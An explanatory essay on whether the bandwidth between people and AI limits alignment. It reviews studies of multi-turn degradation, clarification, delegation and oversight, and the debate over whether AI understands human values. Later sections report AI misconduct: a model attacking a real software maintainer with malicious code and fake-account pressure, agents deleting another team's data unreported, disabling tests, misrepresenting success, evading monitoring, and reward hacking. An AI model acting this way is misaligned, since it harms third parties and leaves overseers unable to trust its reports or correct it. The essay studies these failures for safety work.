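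When an instruction arrived in pieces over several messages, 15 models performed 39 percent worse on average across six types of task. When the same pieces arrived as a list in a single message, the models kept 95 percent of their original performance. The user sent about the same number of bits in both cases, so the loss came from what the models did between messages. They tended to guess at missing details, offer a finished solution too soon, and then stick to it.

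The models could often still solve the problem, but less reliably. Their best results for each instruction fell by only 16 percent, while the gap between their best and worst results more than doubled. All 15 models are now old, and the strongest were Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, repeated the idea with newer models and more realistic users, who also corrected earlier details or moved on to a related task. These are the success rates for GPT-5.5, in percent:

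| How the user gave the instructions | Maths | Database queries | Search | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Some details added later | 96 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Some details corrected later | 97 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Switches from related tasks | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All of these, over up to seven messages | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

In maths, GPT-5.5 handled late details and corrections almost as well as complete requests. Switching tasks was harder, because the model had to keep some of what the user had said earlier and ignore the rest. The drop from 86 to 80 percent in programming amounts to only three of 50 tasks and may be chance.

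*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from testing eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 414 tasks. The models averaged 91.7 percent correct when everything was in one message, and 55.4 percent when the same information came in pieces. The drop varied widely by subject. GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96 to 93 percent in programming, but from 94 to 43 percent in database queries.

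The database figure looks suspicious because five of the eight models, which differ a lot in ability, got either 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks right. This suggests that the way the test breaks up these tasks keeps scores down, whatever the model. The average drop of 36 percentage points may therefore exaggerate the problem, though most models also did clearly worse in maths, where scores don't cluster this way.

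Chen and colleagues also had users propose a change and then reject it. For example, a shopper buying four bags might ask about buying two, then decide to stick with four. The correct answer stays the same, but average accuracy fell from 55.4 to 47.4 percent. In about 60 percent of the new errors, the final answer contained the rejected idea. With four rejected proposals instead of one, accuracy in a smaller group of models fell by about 21 percentage points. Even four rounds of harmless clarification lowered accuracy by 8 points.

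This weakens one of the better arguments for a faster channel, that it leaves time for more rounds of correction. An extra round helps less if it also adds another abandoned idea that may confuse the model.

Researchers disagree somewhat about the cause. *MAIGO* (2026) attributes the problem mainly to the model's own earlier replies, which stay in the conversation and contaminate later ones. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models are capable enough but misjudge what the user means. Both explanations concern how the model handles messages it has already received.

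Training can recover much of the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, to wait to answer while the user was still adding details, which raised the model's accuracy from 45 to 72 percent. Reminders also help, but less. When Tack and colleagues restated the user's whole current request in every message, GPT-5.5's success rate on database queries after the task changed rose from 65 to 75 percent, below the 80 percent it reached with a single message. A user who notices that a conversation has gone wrong can also copy the relevant details into a new one, which takes a few seconds with an ordinary keyboard.

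### Questions and templates

The jump from 6 to 49 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna shows how much an AI can gain from asking questions. But Luna had instructions to clarify important details, which agents don't reliably do by themselves. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that agents need and finds that they rarely ask for help at the right time. It also penalises unnecessary questions, because working with an agent that asks fifty of them may take longer than doing the work by hand.

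Asking users what they want is harder when they reveal their preferences only gradually or indirectly. For example, a traveler who mentions an early meeting may want a hotel room near the office, and the model has to notice the hint and ask about it. Cheng Qian and colleagues tested this in 2025 with UserBench, in which simulated users plan a trip. Even the best models of the time uncovered fewer than 30 percent of the users' preferences by asking.

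Questions can also help people who haven't thought their request through. In 2023, Belinda Li and colleagues had a language model interview people about topics such as which articles they would like to read and when it is acceptable to steal food. The model asked open questions or invented borderline cases for people to judge. It often predicted people's later decisions better from these answers than from prompts they had written themselves. People also found the interview less work than writing a prompt, and said it raised points they hadn't considered.

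These people used an ordinary keyboard, so the improvement came from better questions. The borderline cases are especially useful when a user would recognise a bad result but can't think of it in advance. For example, an AI might ask the daughter whether a first-floor restaurant would be acceptable. She can answer in one word, and the AI learns something she might have left out of even a very long message.

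A template can serve a similar purpose. *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Peng, 2026) compared short requests with prompts that covered eight points, including purpose, audience and tone. In Peng's tool, the user states only the task and a language model drafts the other seven points for her to check, so she doesn't have to type much more than she would for a short request.

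Across 60 tasks and three models, the fuller prompts raised the average score for meeting the user's goal from 4.34 to 4.61 out of 5. They helped most with business analysis, where a short request could mean many things. The short requests did better for travel planning. When the researchers sent the eight points as computer-readable code instead of ordinary sentences, the score fell to 4.09, although the code was meant to convey the same intent.

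These results deserve some caution because Peng works for the company behind the tool and the scores came from another language model. For short requests, that model had to infer what the user probably wanted, so no real user confirmed that the fuller prompts matched their intent. The models were also older.

### Speaking instead of typing

Sherry Ruan and colleagues found in 2016 that people entered text on a phone about three times as fast by speaking as by typing. They measured how quickly people could enter phrases, not whether spoken prompts get better work out of an AI. A direct test would give people the same tasks, have half speak their prompts and half type them, and let them judge the results without knowing which prompts produced them.

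Letting people talk instead of type should help somewhat. If people write "a toast for Taylor" partly because typing on a phone is a nuisance, they will probably say more when they can talk, and some of what they add will be what the AI needs. Yang and colleagues found that unstated requirements were met about 23 percent less often than stated ones, so each important detail a user adds is useful.

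Speech may also create new problems. People who think aloud tend to propose things and then take them back, which makes models less accurate even within one message. When Chen and colleagues added a proposal and its rejection to the end of otherwise complete requests, average accuracy fell from 92 to 84 percent. A program that tidied up the transcript before sending it might prevent this, but it would have to identify which ideas the speaker had dropped.

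For large jobs, typing takes too little time to explain why clients leave things out. If a complete description of one of the Upwork projects took 1,000 words, an average typist would need about 20 minutes to enter it, and someone dictating would need a little over 6. On a job worth at least $4,000, a client who knew all the requirements would have had good reason to spend 20 minutes typing them.

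### How users spend their time

In 2022, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues recorded 21 programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, and had them label what they were doing at each moment. The programmers spent about 22 percent of their time checking and thinking about suggestions and only about 12 percent writing prompts, so a faster way to enter prompts could have sped up only a small part of their work.

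By the bottleneck test, an instant channel for prompts could have saved these programmers at most 12 percent of their time. Dictation at three times their typing speed could have saved at most 8 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because the time spent on prompts includes working out what to write. (The programmers also typed some of the code themselves, which a faster keyboard would have sped up, but that isn't communication with the AI.)

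In 2022, Copilot mostly completed a few lines of code at a time. Today's agents can work for hours on one request, so the user writes fewer prompts for each piece of finished work and has much more to check. Users probably spend an even smaller share of their time typing as a result, although someone who supervises several agents may write prompts all day.

Reducing the number of rounds should save more time than making each one faster. In a small survey by Peng, 20 users recalled needing 3.3 follow-up prompts per task before they used the template and 1.1 afterwards. In the earlier example of a 200-word draft, each round takes 67 seconds, 7 of them for typing. At those speeds, eliminating the typing would save about 23 seconds over 3.3 rounds, while avoiding 2.2 rounds would save almost two and a half minutes. Such recollections are unreliable, but even if the template spared users only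 half a round, it would save more time than eliminating the typing.

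## Do fast AI systems need more guidance than people can send?

An agent that works for hours on one request makes many decisions that its user never hears about. Even if she explained clearly what she wanted, she may be too slow to steer it, because it makes many choices in the time she takes to make one. Musk's comparison of people to trees also relies on this argument from pace, which is harder to answer than the claim that instructions contain too few bits.

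Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made this argument long before Musk. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the common assumption that people can always interfere with a machine they have built. He argued that they may not understand what it is doing until long after it has finished, when their criticism no longer matters. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training.

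One of his examples is a driver who reacts too late to stop her car before it hits a wall. Her message to the brakes contains about one bit, so the problem is delay rather than bandwidth. If an agent makes 100 decisions a second and its user takes a quarter of a second to react, it will make 25 more decisions before she can stop it. An implant that cut her reaction time by a tenth of a second would reduce that to 15.

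Another example is a bottle factory programmed to produce as much as possible. The owner goes bankrupt because he finds out six months too late that he should have stopped production. He could have said "stop" at any time, but he didn't know he needed to. Wiener compares this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work normally but he can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position.

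A faster machine also needs more frequent checks. If the owner checks his stock once a month, he can lose a month's production. If the factory becomes a thousand times faster, he has to check every 43 minutes to keep the possible loss the same.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In the 1950s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a limit on what any controller can do. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it as

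V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V is variety, the number of possibilities, measured here in bits. D is the set of possible disturbances, R is the set of responses available to the controller, and E is the set of outcomes. K is the variety that disappears without any response, as when thick walls keep a house warm. Apart from K, a controller can reduce uncertainty about the outcome by at most the number of bits its signals carry.

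Suppose an online shop receives 16 equally common kinds of complaint, each needing a different remedy, and the manager answers by pressing one of four buttons. The complaints have a variety of 4 bits and her responses have 2, so at least 2 bits of uncertainty remain. Each button gives the right remedy for one kind of complaint, so the other 12 kinds get the wrong remedy. If each remedy settled two kinds of complaint, K would be 1 bit and her four buttons would cover eight kinds.

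Now suppose 100 complaints arrive every second. Settling them takes 400 bits, so at the expert typist's 10 bits per second, the manager could settle two or three a second. A channel a thousand times faster would have enough capacity, but she would still have to read and decide 100 complaints a second.

A controller can sometimes succeed with less variety than its environment. People sometimes quote the law as requiring at least as much, but that version leaves out K. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of a bacterium, which can only change how often it moves at random, yet usually finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment.

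### Sending a policy instead of commands

The standard answer to the argument from pace is delegation. The manager could write, "Refund anything under $50, replace faulty goods, and send me threats of legal action." An expert typist can type those 85 characters in under 9 seconds, and they may settle thousands of complaints. Ashby's law still holds, but the AI now supplies the variety by matching remedies to complaints.

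After that, the manager only needs to send information about cases in which the AI couldn't have predicted her decision. Choosing a remedy for each of 10,000 complaints would take 40,000 bits, or a little over an hour. If her policy leaves 1 percent of them unsettled, she needs to send 400 bits, which takes 40 seconds.

The number of actions still matters. If the shop grows to a million complaints and 1 percent are still surprising, she again has to send 40,000 bits. Delegation keeps up with a growing system only if the share of surprising cases falls, which happens if one decision settles all later cases of the same kind.

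Reading the surprising cases takes much longer than answering them. If each one takes her 30 seconds to read, she can get through 960 in an eight-hour day. At 10 bits per second, she could send 72,000 decisions in the same time, about 75 times the number of cases she can read. Reading is therefore the bottleneck, and a faster way of sending decisions would hardly help.

### When a policy isn't enough

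A policy can fail in a new situation because the AI doesn't notice that the situation is new. Suppose a customer writes that a wheel came off a pram and her baby was hurt. The policy is to replace faulty goods, so the AI agent sends another pram of the same model. The manager would have stopped selling that model at once, but the agent didn't ask her because the policy seemed to cover the case.

Wiener had the same worry about war. Nobody can train a machine on enough real nuclear wars, so its designers would have to train it on war games. If the game's rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country's survival.

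Corrections come too late for irreversible steps, but these seem fairly rare so far. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's models, and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took a million actions a day would take 8,000 irreversible ones. Approving or rejecting each one takes at most 1 bit, so a person sending 10 bits per second could send all the answers in about 13 minutes. But reading the requests at 30 seconds each would take about 67 hours.

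Checking only irreversible actions would also miss harm that builds up gradually. The bottle factory's owner could have scrapped any single bottle at little cost, but he couldn't undo the bankruptcy.

A goal can also become wrong over time. Maximum production may have been the right aim when the owner chose it but the wrong one once demand fell. He could have prevented this by adding "stop when 50,000 bottles are unsold", if he had thought of it. An agent's working version of a goal may also change as it writes notes for itself or passes tasks to other agents. "Make the customer happy" could become "close the complaint", and every later step would then serve the wrong aim.

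### How many bits does agreement take?

Delegation works best when the person and the AI would decide most cases the same way. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has studied how much communication they may need to reach that agreement. He released the first version of his results in 2025 as *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* and the final version in 2026 as *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*.

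In his model, *N* agents, some human and some AI, have to agree on *M* tasks, which can stand for objectives such as honesty or privacy. Each task has *D* possible states of the world and a function that assigns each state a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different priors and different partial knowledge of the true state. They take turns announcing the score they expect, and update their beliefs after each message. They agree when, with high probability, any two agents' expected scores differ by no more than a tolerance *ε* on every task.

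Nayebi proves that in the worst case, whatever method they use, the number of bits they need grows at least in proportion to

*M* × *N*² × log(1/*ε*)

The number of bits needed doubles when the number of objectives doubles, and quadruples when the number of agents doubles. The formula leaves out a constant. If that constant is 1 and the logarithm is base 2, one person and one AI need about 27,000 bits to agree on 1,000 objectives to within 1 percent. The typist could send those bits in 44 minutes.

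A stronger bound holds if each bit shifts the agents' beliefs only moderately and they begin by building a shared prior in a particular way:

*M* × *N*² × (*Dν* + log(1/*ε*))

Here *ν* measures how far apart their priors are. *D* can be very large, because 30 yes-or-no features can describe about a billion states. With that many states and a *ν* of 0.1, one person and one AI would need about 430 million bits for a single objective, again taking the constant as 1. That would take 16 months at 10 bits per second.

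With Musk's thousandfold speed-up, it would take about 12 hours. But ten more yes-or-no features would multiply *D* by 1,024 and bring the time back to 16 months. If they had shared a prior from the start, only the general bound of about 27 bits would apply. In this model, a shared prior can save far more time than a faster channel.

Nayebi assumes perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power and messages without noise. He calls this a best case, since real people and AI systems would find agreement harder. However, the bounds are worst-case results, which show that some combinations of objectives and priors need this many bits, but not that human values do. Human values may need fewer, since honesty and privacy, for example, have a lot in common, and an AI that has learned about one may need less explanation of the other. The model also counts any agreement as success, even if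 the person was right and gave in to the AI.

Nayebi calculates an upper limit on how many steps one particular procedure might take to bring two agents into agreement. For agents with limited computing power, a shared prior and very loose tolerances, that limit is far larger than the number of atoms in the universe. Because it is only an upper limit for one procedure, it doesn't prove that agreement is that hard.

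Nayebi's result about rare events seems more relevant to practice. If agents learn about each other's beliefs by drawing samples, they need about a million samples to find a disagreement that arises in one case in a million. He therefore recommends keeping the list of objectives short, delegating, revealing details gradually, and concentrating checks on situations where mistakes are most dangerous.

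### How often people step in

Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code, its programming agent, gave it more freedom than new users did but also interrupted it more often. Newer users let it act without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people who had used it 750 times. New users interrupted it in about 5 percent of turns and experienced users in about 9 percent, where a turn is the period between a user's message and the moment the agent stops.

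Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve actions one by one, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, as they should when delegating. But the numbers are also consistent with users missing many problems, because nobody can count the times they should have interrupted but didn't.

In 32 percent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, and in 5 percent they changed the requirements. Others stopped the agent because it was slow or they already had what they needed. If experienced users had the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupted to give such guidance in only about one turn in 30. These figures don't include any corrections users made after a turn had ended.

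The agent also stopped on its own to ask for guidance. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In a sample of these stops, 35 percent were to offer a choice between approaches and 13 percent were to clarify a vague request. Such questions help with the problem of the bottle factory because the user doesn't have to notice on her own that the agent needs her input.

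Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent therefore did more work without needing more steering. However, these data are almost a year old and half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so they show little about today's agents on their longest jobs.

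### Reading what the AI did

People read text at 28 to 45 bits per second, faster than they produce it, but they have far more to read than to produce. A group of agents that writes a million words a day produces about 5 million characters. At 1 bit per character, one person would need between 31 and 50 hours to read a single day's output.

Judging the text takes longer than reading it. Suppose an engineer's agents write 4,500 lines of code a day, at 40 characters a line. She could skim them in one to two hours, but checking them carefully at 300 lines an hour would take 15 hours.

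Asking a person to approve every step uses her time badly. If she reads every request and approves 99 out of 100, each answer carries about 0.08 bits on average. If she gets tired and clicks "OK" without reading, it carries none. The programmer Simon Willison calls this confirmation fatigue, and prefers Claude Code's auto mode, in which software checks the agent's actions instead. He points out that auto mode would have let the action through in 11 percent of cases.

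A person can read a 500-word summary of a million words in about a minute and a half. But the summary leaves out most of the detail, so it is useful only if it includes what the reader would have wanted to know, and the reader has to trust whoever wrote it to make that choice.

Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) explains why studying a bad summary more closely can't repair it. An observer of a very large system can't take in everything, so has to settle for partial knowledge that is good enough for the purpose. Simplifying means treating different states as the same, and the difference between them can't be recovered from the summary. A report that the factory made 300,000 bottles this month may be accurate, but if it doesn't separate sold bottles from unsold ones, the owner can't tell from it that he should stop making them.

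A second AI could write its own summary or check the first AI's summary for errors. If each AI misses 10 percent of problems independently, both will miss only 1 percent. But if they were trained in similar ways and miss the same problems, the second AI catches nothing new, and the user has little more reason to trust the result.

She can test that trust by reading a random sample of the agent's actions in full. If 1 percent of them are faulty, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one faulty action. Sampling is the best way to handle the difference in speed, because reading 300 actions at 30 seconds each takes two and a half hours whether the agent took a hundred thousand actions or a billion. But if only one action in a million is faulty, the same sample has a 0.03 percent chance of including one.

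To find rare faults, the manager needs to know where to look, or have a program check every action. The program could test that no refund exceeds the price the customer paid, and she would have to read only the failures. That test would not have flagged the second pram, because the agent didn't issue a refund.

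## Can an AI understand what people want and still not do it?

The agent that sent a second pram after the accident had misjudged what its manager wanted, and one more sentence in her policy might have prevented the mistake. Suppose instead that the agent knew she would want to stop selling the pram, but sent another anyway because training had rewarded it for closing complaints quickly. A more detailed policy would then mostly repeat what the agent already knew.

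One way to tell these failures apart is to ask the agent separately what it should do about a pram that loses a wheel. If it answers that nobody should get another one, it already has the information. Telling a listener something it considers 99 percent likely conveys only about 0.01 bits, however fast the channel is.

### The debate over what GPT-4 showed

Researchers argued about this distinction once language models could handle everyday requests sensibly. Barnett (2023) claimed in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 should make alignment look easier than writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), co-founded by Yudkowsky, had suggested.

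Barnett thinks people confuse three achievements. The first is an AI that understands human values, though people can't necessarily use that understanding, because the AI might lie or stay silent. The second, which is more useful, is a function that people can consult and that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. The third is an AI that cares about those ratings, in the sense that they guide what it does. Barnett argued that GPT-4 came close to the second, since anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a reasonable answer, but he didn't claim that it had reached the third.

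He supported this with older texts. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, and said the first difficulty was that the goal Mickey gave the broom left out other things Mickey cared about. The broom pursued the goal it was given, so this is a problem of specifying the goal.

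Barnett gives the same reading of Rob Bensinger's essay about a genie that "knows but doesn't care". Bensinger, also at MIRI, imagines a superintelligence that comes to understand human values fully but still follows the flawed goal its programmers gave it earlier.

Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Soares replied that they had always expected a capable AI to work out what people value, and that the hard part was making it care. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda supports their account, warning that an AI could be smart enough to figure out the intended goals and still not pursue them. It compares this with human evolution. People know that sexual pleasure evolved because it led to reproduction, but that doesn't make them reject contraceptives.

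There is also a technical reason to doubt that a function with ordinary human judgment is good enough. Suppose it wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. If someone tests it on ten harmful plans, it will probably reject them all. But an AI that searches through a million harmful plans will find about 100 that the function approves, and if one of these gets the highest rating, the AI will choose it.

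*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* replies to the comparison with evolution. Natural selection couldn't aim people's motives directly at genetic fitness, but today's AIs understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early. This makes those concepts more likely to shape what the AIs try to do, although the essay accepts that an AI can know what honesty means without being motivated by it.

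Barnett seems right that MIRI presented it as difficult both to specify human values and to make an AI care about them. His critics are right that they never expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values, and Barnett agrees. Timing explains much of the disagreement. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language this well so early. If AI couldn't understand people's values until it was superintelligent, that understanding would come too late to help anyone build it safely.

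Because an AI gains this understanding early, people don't have to spell out their values from scratch, but the AI still might not act on what it has learned.

### An attack the model itself called harmful

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended limits of a hacking test. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual safeguards against hacking off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the test's limits in ways that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

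In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The model had described the maintainer as a simulated part of the test. This looks like a factual mistake that better information should correct. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) checked whether it would in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its history into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the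 maintainer and the limits of the task.

Once Mythos 5 had about four extra pieces of information, it answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet even with all 16, it attacked in every run.

An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the summary also contained a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. An expert typist could enter those three words in just over a second, so a slow channel wouldn't have prevented anyone from sending them. The three remaining attacks are harder to blame on missing information. Such prohibitions would also normally appear in the user's or developer's instructions, where a model might follow them more reliably.

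It's less clear that Mythos 5 was considering the harm while it attacked, because a direct question may prompt a model to consider something it would otherwise have ignored. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about real-world harm. Making an agent answer the question before each risky step might therefore prevent some attacks.

But the answers can be biased too. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often pointed to a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, though a human programmer who used such assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every instance they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning, because the errors favoured the answer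 that would let the model continue its task.

They then ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and the other six in 8 percent or less. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of runs it said the results it was seeing were fabricated. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm. Anthropic's newer models attacked in at most 1 percent of runs, but they also more often suspected an alignment test, so they might behave worse when they don't suspect one.

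Barnett predicted that near-future AIs would not fail dramatically on tasks like filling Mickey's cauldron. Mythos 5 pursued its assigned goal much as the broom did, but it could explain what was wrong with its behaviour when asked. This supports both Barnett's view that models can identify what people value and his critics' view that identifying it isn't enough.

Anthropic reports a separate set of incidents in which people told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A correct message might have prevented at least some of what followed.

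### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Agents also ignore people's intentions on ordinary tasks. The security company Gray Swan tests how often they cheat on such tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

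These are some of the results from December 2026, taken from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Runs with cheating, average over 25 scenarios |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
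| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

All the models faced the same scenarios, so the amount of information people sent them can't explain the nearly 80-fold difference between the best and the worst. Differences in understanding could still explain part of it, because some models may be worse at recognising that a shortcut defeats the purpose of the task. The percentages don't distinguish those cases from deliberate cheating.

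*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting success in around 2 percent of them, and of agents evading monitoring in a similar share. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that they shouldn't disable tests, then quietly did it anyway, so repeating the rule to them would have added almost nothing.

### How training rewards what only looks right

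During training, developers can reward only what they or their programs can measure. If the measure is imperfect, an agent can learn to score well on it without doing what people want. This problem is called reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

Suppose an agent is learning to fix software bugs and gets a reward whenever all the tests pass. In 99 of 100 attempts it tries an honest repair, which works 40 percent of the time. In the other attempt it changes the tests so that they always pass. If each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to how often it earns a reward, the odds of cheating grow by a factor of

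1 / 0.4 = 2.5

per round. After five rounds, the agent cheats in about half of its attempts, and after ten in 99 percent.

This process need not make the agent forget that changing the tests is wrong. If developers also reward it for correctly answering questions about right and wrong, it can learn to give the right answer in conversation and still cheat while working. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's alignment training similarly carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They also suspect that training favoured completing tasks, but say their evidence for this is fairly indirect because they don't know the details of the training.

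A model that learns to cheat on some tasks may also misbehave on others. According to InternetUA, an Anthropic study from August 2026 found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

### Would better feedback have prevented it?

*My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* gives a simple answer to such worries: avoid rewarding AIs for bad actions. In the bug-fixing example, this can work even if reviewers miss some of the cheating. If they catch 90 percent of cheating attempts and withhold the reward, cheating is rewarded in 10 percent of attempts and honest work in 40 percent. The odds of cheating then fall by a factor of four each round.

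The outcome is very different if ten kinds of cheat are equally common at first and the reviewers always catch nine but always miss the tenth. The nine disappear, but the tenth keeps its full advantage over honest work. After eight rounds, it accounts for about 60 percent of the agent's attempts. As with biased labels, more feedback from the same reviewers would only make that cheat more common.

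Whether this is a communication problem depends on what the reviewer knows. Suppose she sees the agent delete the other team's file, but her form only lets her record whether the agent freed up enough space. She has information that would improve the training and no way to send it. One extra tick box would let her report the deletion, and a richer channel would let her explain what the agent should have done instead. In this case, the agent's later misbehaviour results from poor communication during training, even if it understands the rule perfectly by the time it is deployed.

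If she sees only a report that the agent has freed up 9,100 megabytes, she will approve, and a faster channel will just deliver her approval sooner. The information she lacks has to come from the agent, and an agent that has learned to hide its mistakes won't volunteer it.

She could often find out by checking more carefully, but training may involve millions of attempts. As with the manager's complaints, reading the attempts would take her far longer than sending her verdicts.

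Developers can instead use an AI model as the checker, drawing on the understanding that impressed Barnett. A model that recognizes that a file belongs to another team can flag its deletion millions of times without tiring. But training also rewards the agent for anything the checker wrongly approves, so people still need to look for cheats that neither the agent nor the checker would flag.
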